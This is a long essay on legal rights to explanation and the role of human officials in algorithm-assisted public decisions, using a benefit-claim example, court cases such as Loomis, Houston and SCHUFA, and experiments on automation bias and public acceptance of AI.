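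French law also covers decisions that rest only partly on an algorithm. The administrative code entitles people to learn on request how much the algorithm contributed, which data it processed, and the parameters and weights applied to their situation. The office in our example uses a simple formula, so it would have to reveal what each factor added to the score. This comes close to level 5, how the model works inside. But the law protects certain secrets, including information whose release would hamper the detection of offences, so an office might still withhold a fraud score.

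The Constitutional Council ruled on mixed decisions again in 2020. Some universities used algorithms to help sort applications, while committees of teachers made the choices. The Council accepted that the committees' deliberations on each applicant could stay confidential. But it held that, after admissions were over, every university must publish the criteria it had used and how far it had relied on algorithms.

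In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice set a similar limit for the screening of airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The governing directive requires authorities to use criteria fixed in advance, and the Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human intervention. Górski cites the Court's reasoning that if nobody can trace why a system flagged someone, that person may lose the right to an effective remedy in court. The Court did not consider it enough that officers had to review every match individually, because it feared that an opaque system would make their review pointless too.

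### Secret scores in American courts

In the United States, challenges to secret scores have relied on due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow a fair procedure before it takes someone's liberty or property. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that included scores from COMPAS, software that rated him a high risk. Loomis could check the questionnaire answers but not how the software weighed them, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret.

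The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. Judges also had to explain the other factors that independently supported the sentence. The court required reports containing the scores to carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores are based on groups of offenders, and that some studies have raised concerns about the treatment of minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

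Górski reads *Loomis* as accepting an unexplained score when the decision has a separate rationale. The tenant's case closely fits that description, since the bank transfers gave the official a separate ground. But a separate rationale protects Loomis, the defendant, only if the judge would have reached it without the score. A judge who has just read "high risk" may give the same criminal record more weight, and a written statement of the other factors would not reveal this.

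In 2017, a federal trial judge held that teachers in Houston could take their due process claim against their school district to trial, because they had no meaningful way to ensure that their performance scores were correct. The district rated teachers partly by software that estimated how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and it used the ratings in decisions to dismiss teachers. The supplier, SAS, kept its method secret, so teachers could not reproduce or check their scores. Correcting an error could mean recalculating everyone else's score, and the district did not want to do this for individual mistakes.

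The judge did not order SAS to reveal its method. He reasoned that if the district's policy conflicted with due process, the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. *Houston* is a weaker precedent than *Loomis* because it was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge. But it applied a stricter standard than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where an intelligible explanation was enough even if CK could not recalculate her score.

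In the first of the two American cases, a Wisconsin judge had to justify the sentence on grounds other than the score, but in Houston a teacher could lose a job because of a score. The United States still has no general right to an explanation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and its more specific rules mostly concern private firms. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. That statutory duty remains, although in May 2025 the federal consumer finance agency withdrew guidance that had barred lenders from claiming their models were too complex to explain. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027, under a law it re-enacted in May 2026.

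### When an official's involvement removes the protection

Much of the protection in the GDPR depends on the word "solely" in Article 22. The Court of Justice interpreted it in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and said it merely informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

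The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency, which could explain it, would not count as having made a decision. As Rijo recounts, the official guidelines on Article 22 also require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", so the article still applies when an official signs whatever the software recommends.

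In the tenant's case, the official read the bank statements and found a separate ground for refusal, so the refusal was probably not solely automated. The selection for review was solely automated, because every claim scoring 0.60 or more goes to an official. Article 22 covers that selection only if a review affects the tenant significantly enough. A few days' delay probably would not be significant enough, but months without help with the rent might be. If officials routinely refused high-scoring claims without reading the files, the score itself would count as the decision under the *SCHUFA* test.

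The United Kingdom has kept a similar boundary but permits more solely automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, its version of the GDPR has allowed most significant decisions to be based solely on automated processing, provided the organisation offers certain safeguards. Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result.

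If the official had read the file carefully, a British tenant would therefore have no right under Article 22C to learn about the score. General public law still applies, including the official's duty to make reasonable inquiries. Huq argues that this duty should include checking whether the software is reliable. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but particular statutes or fairness often require them.

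Drawing the line at human involvement makes sense for the refusal but not for the selection. An official who really considers the evidence can give reasons, listen to objections and correct mistakes, so the person affected has less need to understand the software. That holds for the refusal because it rested on transfers the tenant can dispute. But a careful reading of the file cannot show whether the software picked the right people to investigate. Reviewers could refuse only claims that deserve it and still examine seasonal workers far more often than anyone else. Under a rule like Article 22C, the more conscientious the reviewers are, the more certain it is that claimants have no right to information about the selection.

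### Whether the duties are easy to meet

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American authorities can use machine learning and still meet their existing legal duties. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires government to give reasons for what it does. They argue that American law requires agencies to give good reasons, but not to let the public see everything. An agency can explain what its algorithm is meant to predict, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests, without tracing how it reached each result. Courts are likely to accept such an explanation because they usually defer to agencies on technical questions.

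Due process does not change Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion. American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing the person's interest, the government's interest (including cost), the risk of error and the value of further safeguards. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than officials do, the risk of error favours using it. Coglianese and Lehr accept that agencies must disclose enough for people to challenge a decision, but they expect that this will usually not require releasing source code.

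Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because, in his view, they satisfy the letter of transparency rules without helping the people who receive them. Developers designed the usual explanation methods to improve their own models. When researchers showed such explanations to lawyers, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret the passages that the software had highlighted as important. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian court required only very general information, namely the weights that a system gave to each factor across all cases. Such figures can mislead. For example, income may carry half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular application.

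He proposes that the right to an explanation include a legal justification, which sets out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them. He compares a bank that relies on a credit score with a Polish judge who relies on an expert witness. The judge may follow the expert almost every time, but cannot justify the judgment just by saying that an expert decided.

Freiesleben and colleagues showed that common explanation methods do not prove a decision wrong. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which found that most research meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that the duty to give reasons works partly by making a human decision-maker think again, which an explanation generated for the recipient does not do.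 It warns that such explanations may be better at strengthening the decision-maker's authority.

Coglianese and Lehr disagree with Górski less than it seems. They ask whether an agency can comply with the law, while Górski asks whether compliance helps the person affected. If courts accept a general account of a system, an agency can easily meet its duty to explain, but an account that general may be of little use to a refused tenant. The duty is not always easy to meet, however. In *Houston*, the district could not offer teachers any way to check their scores.

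Górski's criticism is also stronger for banks than for public authorities. He writes about credit scoring, where an applicant might receive only an account of the software. A benefits office must already tell the tenant the facts and the rule behind a refusal, which is roughly the justification Górski wants. If an official says that the office counted four transfers as income, and it did, that explanation is not a fiction. His criticism still applies to the score, and it would apply to the whole decision if the office treated the score as the reason for refusing.

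### The level of understanding each rule secures

The table applies the five-level scale to a tenant who has the relevant legal right. *Loomis* concerned sentencing and *Houston* concerned employment, so for these cases the table shows what the same approach would mean for benefits.

| Rule | When it applies | Levels it secures | What the tenant could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons | Decisions with more than trivial effects, automated or not | 2 and the official's half of 3 | The income rule and the four transfers |
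| GDPR Article 15 | Solely automated decisions, including scores that others rely on heavily | 1, the software's half of 3 and an outline of 4 | That without the move, the score would have been 0.50 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Decisions on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if an official takes part | 1 and 3 | That the score led to the review and the transfers to the refusal |
| French administrative code | Decisions based wholly or partly on an algorithm, with exceptions for secrets | 1, 3 and, for simple models, 5 | The weight of each factor in the score |
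| UK Article 22C | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | 1 and some of 3 | Nothing about the score, because an official reviewed the claim |
| *Loomis* | Scores that inform a decision with independent grounds | 1, the official's half of 3 and some of 4 | The official's grounds, with a warning about the score's known weaknesses |
| *Houston* | Scores that can themselves cost someone a job | Enough of 3 and 5 to check the score | How to recalculate the score, or else the office could not rely on it |

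The official's reasons have the firmest legal protection, because the duty to give them does not depend on how much of the work a machine did. Level 5 has the least protection. Only the French code and the approach in *Houston* come close to protecting it, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rejects a bare formula as an explanation. Most of these rules also give little protection to level 4, how the system is built and performs. A tenant could use every European right in the table and still not learn how often reviews find nothing wrong, or whether seasonal workers are reviewed more often.

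Level 1 is the weak point for decisions that an official signs. Article 86 could give the tenant a full account of what the score did, but only if the tenant asks for it. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not oblige the office to tell the tenant that it used a score.

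## What the official must understand, in law and in practice

A tenant whose letter says "an official decided" will assume that somebody weighed the claim. If the official only signed what the software produced, the letter is misleading. The official's role also matters legally, because protections such as Britain's Article 22C do not apply when a human takes a meaningful part in the decision. English law has few rules about advice from computers, but it has older rules about what decision-makers must find out and what they may leave to others. Lawyers are now working out how these apply to an official who is given a risk score.

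### The duty to inquire

The duty to inquire comes from a dispute over grammar schools in Tameside. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to replace selective schools with comprehensives, which left little time to choose pupils for the coming year. The Secretary of State for Education considered this unreasonable, partly because teachers had threatened not to help with the selection, and ordered the council to carry out the old plan. In 1976 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils without their help.

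Huq argues that when an AI tool materially influences a decision, this duty covers the tool's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more an authority relies on the tool, the more it should find out. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly advises councils in *AI in local decision making* that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

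In the benefit case, understanding suitability means knowing that the office's software picks out claims worth checking but cannot determine whether a transfer from a sister is income. Understanding reliability includes knowing that a score of 0.72 does not mean a 72 percent chance of an error. Officials found errors in only 30 percent of the claims they reviewed last year, and in 18 percent of those from seasonal workers. An official who does not know this may open the file believing the tenant has probably done something wrong, although most tenants under review have not. The official can understand all of this without reaching level 5.

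Courts seldom enforce the duty strictly. In 2014 distant relatives of Richard III complained that the government had not consulted widely enough before allowing his reburial in Leicester. The court replied that an authority decides for itself which inquiries to make, and that a challenger must do more than show that further inquiries would have been sensible. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. By that test, an office that had read only its supplier's accuracy report might have done enough.

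Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether this standard is sufficient when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is sufficient, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the less rational it is to know nothing about the system that produced it. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case, when it held that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

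Both proposals depend on a court knowing how much the official relied on the score. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, explains that judicial review normally proceeds without oral evidence or an order to disclose documents. The court relies on the authority's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. So the official who refused the tenant's claim would probably never have to answer questions about the 0.72, and an office that believed the score had played no part would tell the court so. Sales expects that courts will have to admit more expert evidence about algorithms and may have to allow cross-examination of the experts, but that would reveal more about the software than about how much the official relied on it.

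It also matters who has the information. In 2005, in a challenge to a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal refused to assume that a minister knew whatever the department's experts knew. The minister had to have the legally relevant information personally, though a good summary would do. By the same reasoning, even thorough software testing by an office's engineers is of little use until the results reach the official who weighs the score.

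Some of the relevant information may not exist. If the office has never counted how often it reviews seasonal workers needlessly, nobody can tell the official the figure. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether the *Tameside* duty could support a challenge to an authority that fails to collect such information. The answer also matters for level 4, because a tenants' association can only ask for figures that someone has gathered.

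### Delegation and fettering

An official who knows a tool's weaknesses might still leave the decision to it. Under the rule against delegation, whoever receives a power from Parliament may not pass it on without authority. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) describes the rule's purpose as respecting Parliament's choice of decision-maker and keeping it clear who decides and who must answer for the result.

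The rule has a very large exception. Ministers cannot personally make the thousands of decisions that statutes assign to them, and in *Carltona*, a wartime case about a requisitioned factory, the Court of Appeal accepted that their civil servants may act for them. As Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions*, the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so the law treats the decision as the minister's own rather than as a delegated one. Butler concludes that the doctrine has become so permissive that it faces serious challenges in dealing with algorithms. Courts already accept decision letters that name a minister who has never heard of the case, so they may find it hard to object when the official knows almost nothing about it either.

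The rule against fettering, which forbids decision-makers to bind themselves in advance, matters more for an AI-assisted decision. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy as long as the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Courts have not applied this rule evenly. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* describes some cases in which they were stricter about policies than the House of Lords was, and others in which they let decision-makers apply policies almost automatically.

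An office that ordered its officials to refuse every claim scoring above 0.85 would clearly fetter their discretion. The law is less clear when officials follow the software without such an order. Yee-Fui Ng, writing in Australian Public Law's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025), argues that this may be unlawful too. She thinks a formal power to override the system does not fix the problem if officials consistently defer to it, since the AI then makes the decision and the human validates it. Ng's test is better than one that looks only at the official's powers, because the tenant gains nothing from a power that nobody uses. But consistent agreement does not prove deference, since officials who read every file carefully would also agree with a very accurate system almost every time.

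Australian legislation sometimes attributes a decision to a person who did not make it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells departments that a law authorising automated decisions must nominate a person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. Usually a clause treats the computer's decision as that person's. This helps accountability because a tenant knows whom to take to court, but it does not identify who examined the claim.

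Without such a clause, there may be no legal decision even when an official is involved. In 2014 an Australian tax official typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer named Pintarich settle his debt, including interest, with a single payment. The tax office later demanded more interest. Pintarich had believed the letter, but in 2018 the Federal Court ruled against him by two judges to one. It held that the letter did not contain a decision to waive the interest, because a decision requires a mental process and the official had not gone through one.

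Frank Pasquale observes in Australian Public Law's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) that most administrative actions need a rationale when they are taken, so authorities add a human to the process, which reduces the savings they hoped for. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* describes a trend among London councils of designating an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for an AI system. A council that adds an officer to comply but still expects the savings will give that officer little time for each file.

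The official may also depend on people earlier in the process. Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, runs on digital systems in which many people enter and interpret data before a decision is made. Adelmant and Raso (2025), in *Data Entry and Decision Chains*, argue that these long chains spread responsibility among everyone in them. If a clerk had recorded the tenant's move under the wrong year, the official could have read the bank statements carefully and still started from a false score.

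### How officials use the advice

Whether officials defer to a machine is a question of fact. Psychologists call it automation bias when people use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. Researchers first identified it in aircraft cockpits. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* notes that courts had not yet applied administrative law to automation bias, although existing principles might cover it.

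In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc want researchers to take such biases in government more seriously. They had already run three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In samples of 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert.

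The experiment with 904 people also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. When they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. A national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had just broken, and they suspect it had made civil servants more careful.

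The finding of no automation bias is less reassuring than it sounds, because the comparison was with a human expert and people may have trusted both too much. Selective adherence would undermine the usual case for human review. An official who overrides the score for tenants who seem respectable, and follows it for the rest, adds discrimination to a system that might have had none. The result for civil servants is encouraging, but if the scandal explains it, the effect may fade.

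Professionals do not reliably notice that a tool discriminates, either. Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reported in 2025 on an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. They worked in the private sector, but an official reading one file at a time has the same difficulty noticing discrimination.

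The best evidence on real public decisions comes from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. For 1,891 arrests, researchers randomly determined whether the judge would see a risk score before deciding on bail. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) found that the score did not make decisions to impose cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. One county's bail decisions may not be typical of other administrative decisions, where files are thinner and officials see far more of them.

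Most authorities have no such trial and can only count overrides. Override rates differ a great deal. Polish employment advisers changed the category the algorithm had chosen for a jobseeker in only 0.58 percent of cases. Sweden's employment service uses a profiling tool to sort jobseekers in its KROM scheme, and staff there appear to have intervened much more than intended, according to Beckman and his colleagues, who cite a 2021 evaluation by Helge Bennmarker and colleagues.

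The Polish figure makes it unlikely that advisers examined many cases seriously, since the scheme sorted people into just three broad groups and must often have been wrong. But Sweden's higher override rate isn't necessarily better. Staff may have information about a jobseeker that the tool lacks, or they may be replacing a decent prediction with a hunch or a prejudice. Overrides show that officials felt free to disagree, but an authority would have to check how cases turned out to learn whether the officials or the tool had been right.

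The Wisconsin design offers a better measure of the score's influence. Suppose the benefits office hid the score in a random half of its reviews, and officials refused 28 percent of claims when they could see it and 22 percent when they could not. Showing the score would then add about 6 refusals to every 100 reviews, even if every official sincerely denied being influenced. The office could compare appeal outcomes in the two halves to see whether the extra refusals were correct.

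### When explanations make officials more trusting

An obvious remedy is to explain the score to the official. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations can backfire. Two hundred people recruited online judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. They answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with an explanation made with SHAP, the method that divides a result among the factors behind it. The other 98 saw only the answer. The AI was originally 98 percent accurate, so the researchers tampered with its inputs until it was wrong half the time.

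Over the twelve tasks, participants switched on average about once from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and 0.6 times from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good, which is unsurprising because the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss.

People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, which in the researchers' statistical model was directly linked to *fewer* harmful changes, with a coefficient of −0.255. But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both views were linked to more harmful changes (+0.211 and +0.217). The three coefficients add up to 0.173, so the net link was with more harmful changes. Explanations seem to have helped people examine the advice while also giving them a reason not to.

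The evidence for this account is weaker than it first appears. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but they measured trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the tasks. Someone who had just followed the AI several times might call it competent to make sense of having done so. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The experiment gives good grounds to suspect that explanations have a hidden drawback, but it does not establish that they made decisions worse overall.

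Its relevance to officials is limited too. Matschak and colleagues warn that they studied one low-stakes task, one kind of explanation and one level of accuracy. Officials have training, and they must give reasons that a court may read. Matschak and colleagues cite research showing that people think more carefully when they expect to justify a decision. A benefits official also has evidence, such as bank statements, that can settle the question without the AI, whereas a participant looking at a car listing had little other evidence.

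In other respects a benefits office closely resembles the experiment. Officials make many similar decisions, face little personal consequence for a mistake, and rarely learn of one unless someone appeals. Appeals may also take longer to correct mistakes, because large language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, as Boughey (2026) notes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. She also mentions the worry about "cognitive surrender", in which students who let these models do their assignments never develop research and critical thinking skills. New officials who only check an AI's drafts might have the same problem, though we can't infer that from students alone.

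Some of the remedies that Matschak and colleagues propose would suit an office. Officials could record their own view before they see the AI's explanation, and write down why if they then change their minds. The record of their initial view would also help a tenant or a court later. The software could warn officials that an explanation is only an approximation.

### A truthful account of the human's part

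The official's own word is not enough for such an account, because people sincerely misreport what influenced them, as the judges in Chomanski's example did. An official who writes "the score did not influence me" may be honest but mistaken. The letter can still use the office's records to state when the official saw the score, which documents they opened, and whether they could have paid the claim without a manager's approval. Published figures should show how much scores influence officials in general, preferably based on a trial in which some officials work without the score.

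The reasons in the letter must also be the ones the official had when making the decision. In *Doody*, a case about how long prisoners serving life sentences must spend in prison, the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to show "how his mind is working". Sales expects that some authorities with automated systems will try to supply reasons afterwards, which he notes courts strongly resist. A language model makes this more tempting because it can write a fluent justification for any refusal in seconds. If the official signs that text without having reasoned that way, the letter misstates how the decision was made.

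For the tenant in the benefit case, a truthful letter might read:

"Our software gave your claim a score of 0.72 and selected it for review. Officials find an error in about 30 percent of the claims it selects. The official who reviewed yours saw the score first and then read your bank statements. The official refused the claim because they counted four transfers from your sister as income. They could have approved it without asking anyone. The official does not know how the software calculates scores. Our data team tests the software every year and publishes the results."

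This letter can safely admit that the official does not know how the software works, because the refusal rests on the transfers. If the score were the reason, that admission would be fatal. An office whose officials approve recommendations in bulk would have to write: "Software recommended refusing your claim, and an official approved the recommendation without opening your file." Where the law merely treats a computer's decision as a named person's, the letter should say that the computer decided and that this person answers for it. The tenant needs to know which of these happened before choosing how to respond. It is sensible to send proof of the loan after the first letter, but to ask for a person to read the file after either of the others.

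## Experiments on whether AI involvement changes acceptance

Researchers have tested whether people accept a decision more readily when told that an official made it than when told that software did. These experiments have involved thousands of people and nearly always use invented decisions. In a vignette experiment, participants are randomly assigned one version of a short description of a decision, then rate the decision. The groups reading different versions should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference between their average ratings comes from the text. The ratings measure only perceived legitimacy.

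### Politicians, software or both

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* reports an early experiment on the EU's annual budget. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich recruited 572 participants from a German volunteer panel that was not representative of the population. Everyone read about 250 words on how the EU distributes its money and saw the same pie chart of spending. Only the closing paragraph varied. In it, either EU politicians made the decision, an AI system made it alone, or politicians passed what the system suggested.

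Participants answered on five-point scales. For input legitimacy, they rated whether people like them could influence the process. For throughput legitimacy, they rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output legitimacy, they rated separately whether the process would achieve the EU's goals and whether they accepted the decision.

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, used nearly the same questions for a more local decision, where to site wind turbines in Germany. They filed their hypotheses in advance and surveyed 1,205 people in the summer of 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education. In one version, an AI system proposes sites, based partly on data about local acceptance of turbines, and the regional authority approves them. In the other, a citizens' council selects the areas before the authority approves them.

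The table shows how far each arrangement with AI scored above or below the arrangement without it, in points on the five-point scale.

| Rating | EU budget: AI alone | EU budget: AI suggests, politicians pass | Wind power: AI proposes, authority approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of people like me | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Fair, satisfactory, appropriate | −0.35 | +0.07 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
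| Achieves its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (could be chance) | +0.01 (could be chance) |
| I accept the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.06 (could be chance) |

People rated decisions made by AI alone lower than those made by politicians on every measure. When a human institution had to approve the AI's result, they rated it lower only on influence. These differences are modest. The largest, for influence over a budget set by AI alone, corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, so who decides accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in people's answers. With human approval, the correlation for influence is 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 percent. People also rated the existing procedure low on influence, giving the politicians' version an average of only 1.90 out of 5.

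All three versions of the budget experiment showed the same pie chart of spending, but people thought the spending was less likely to achieve its goals when AI had chosen it. Starke and Lünich conclude that perceived performance can differ from actual performance.

The wind experiment is less of a test of AI than its design suggests, because it compared AI with a citizens' council, a rare and unusually direct way to take part in planning. The council would probably have scored higher on influence than an ordinary planning office too. Lünich and colleagues agree and expect a smaller gap between AI and conventional procedures. Participants also saw less contrast between AI and the council than the researchers had intended. When asked how large a part technology played, those who had read about AI gave an average rating of about 3.6 out of 5, and those who had read about the council gave about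 3.2. In the budget experiment, the corresponding averages were 4.2 and 2.1.

With that caution, the absence of a difference in fairness is informative, because the sample was large enough to make a gap of more than about 0.11 points unlikely in either direction. People who already favoured wind power were more likely to accept the decision, while who had made it was barely related to acceptance. The standardised links were 0.63 for prior views on wind power and 0.02 for the decision-maker.

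Half of the participants also read a quotation in which Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, described energy as a weapon. A threat to national security might plausibly make people more willing to use any tool that works quickly, or it might make them want somebody they could hold responsible. The experiment detected neither effect, but this part of it was much less precise. For influence, the quotation could have widened or narrowed the gap between AI and the council by about 0.2 points, nearly the size of the gap itself, and still be consistent with the data. The survey also took place during an energy crisis, and even people who had not seen the quotation rated the role of national security near the middle of the scale. The quotation may therefore have told its readers little they did not already believe.

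### Promised benefits and described risks

Neither German experiment told people much about what might go right or wrong with the software. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, made this the main variable. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through the online panel Prolific to match the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three descriptions, one about tax administration, one about welfare benefits and one about assessing defendants for bail. In each case chance determined which of five versions they read:

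1. Officials do the work, as they do now.
2. AI does routine work, with benefits such as greater efficiency.
3. The same benefits, but the state loses the expertise to manage without AI.
4. The same benefits, but people cannot fully contest what the AI decides.
5. The same benefits, but the AI is opaque and raises concerns about data privacy.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that control was being lost, both on seven-point scales. Compared with the version that left officials in charge, the version that described only the benefits of AI raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to 4.50. Adding any one of the three risks lowered trust below its level in the version with officials and raised the sense of lost control to between 5.36 and 5.43. The share of people above the midpoint for lost control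 was 45 percent with officials in charge and 82 percent among those who read about dependency on AI. The pattern held for tax, welfare and bail. Between 66 and 71 percent of those who had read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues warn of a danger they call "failure by success". A government introduces AI, services improve, trust rises, and the government introduces more AI. The public then learns what it has given up, and trust falls below where it started. The experiment did not track anyone's views through these stages, because each group read a different text within the same few minutes.

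The rise in trust is also hard to attribute to AI itself. Every text about AI described benefits, but the text about officials had no matching paragraph on how well they might perform with, say, more staff. One of the two questions about trust was whether government makes "quick and good decisions", so a text praising efficiency nearly supplied the answer. The fall has the opposite problem, because participants read that AI can be opaque and hard to contest, but not that officials can be too. People who learned that an overworked benefits office loses files and ignores appeals might feel a similar loss of control.

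The fifth version is the most relevant to how much citizens must understand, because it told people that nobody can easily see how the system reaches its results. This alarmed them, but no more than the warnings about dependency and contestability did. Perhaps people care equally about all three, or perhaps any credible warning from a researcher has about this effect. The fifth version also mentioned data privacy in the same paragraph, so it does not isolate the effect of opacity. A pretest with 301 people did confirm that each warning changed the belief it was aimed at. For example, those who read the fourth version agreed less that they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state.

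### How much of the work the human does

Participants in the budget experiment read that politicians "passed" what the AI suggested, but not how closely the politicians reviewed it, so they could imagine anything from a line-by-line debate to a show of hands. If people respond to the mere mention of a human, an authority can gain acceptance by having an official sign the AI's decisions without reviewing them.

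Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked people to judge the fairness of procedures for deploying police, admitting pupils to schools and matching refugees with municipalities. One procedure was wholly human and one wholly automated. In the other two, a human decided with a prediction from an algorithm, either using it only as additional information or mostly just following it. Participants did not learn how any case turned out.

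The human who used the prediction as one source among others scored highest for fairness, above the human working alone, and full automation scored lowest. This order was similar in all three fields, although people rated policing lower overall. Participants thus distinguished between a human who weighed the prediction and one who mostly followed it. They distinguished less between the human who mostly followed it and the human who worked alone, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people do not seem to care much about that difference. This suggests that public opinion may not punish token review. Participants also knew how far the human deferred because the text told them, whereas a tenant who receives a signed refusal has no such information.

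The preference for a human rests partly on a belief about accuracy, since people who thought a procedure more accurate also tended to think it fairer. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* supports this with an experiment on public services in which human input raised acceptance, but the system's accuracy and cost mattered more. People also favoured AI where they thought officials had too much discretion. If many people want a human mainly because they expect fewer mistakes, evidence about mistakes should change their minds. In the bail trial in Wisconsin such evidence would have favoured the judges, but elsewhere it might favour the software.

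*Algorithmic governance* (2025) compared how a representative sample of 3,245 Finnish citizens and 842 top-level administrators judged automated decisions in child protection. Leaving discretion to a human and being transparent about the algorithm each raised perceived legitimacy in both groups, but the effects were larger among administrators. Senior officials who go by their own reactions may therefore overestimate how much human discretion reassures the public.

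In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a self-service kiosk, of the kind a town hall might install, rather than read about one. It was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden researcher simulates a system that appears to work by itself. Each person completed a low-stakes task, renewing an identity card, and a high-stakes one, applying for social housing. About a third dealt with AI alone, a third with AI under human supervision, and a third with a human advised by AI.

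Neither the stakes nor the human's role had a statistically significant effect on the ratings. Aljuneidi and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of standard questionnaires, because in interviews the same people valued human involvement and wanted it to be more than symbolic. A simpler explanation is that the sample was too small. With about 14 people in each group, a study would miss a difference as large as the biggest one in the EU budget experiment roughly three times out of four, so the result is compatible with either no effect of the human's role or a fairly large one. The comparison of stakes is somewhat more sensitive because it compares each person's ratings with their own, but 43 people is still a small sample.

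### Task, country and wording

Taken together, these experiments and older ones give conflicting results. In some, people think human decisions are fairer, in others they prefer the algorithm, and several find no difference. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's review of earlier work contains all three results, sometimes for the same kind of decision. For bail, one American researcher found that people disliked a computer algorithm compared with other expert procedures, while another, in an experiment with 600 participants, found that people thought a judge equally fair with or without a computer's assistance. These two findings may be compatible, because the second experiment kept the judge, and the German results suggest that keeping a human decision-maker removes most of the objection.

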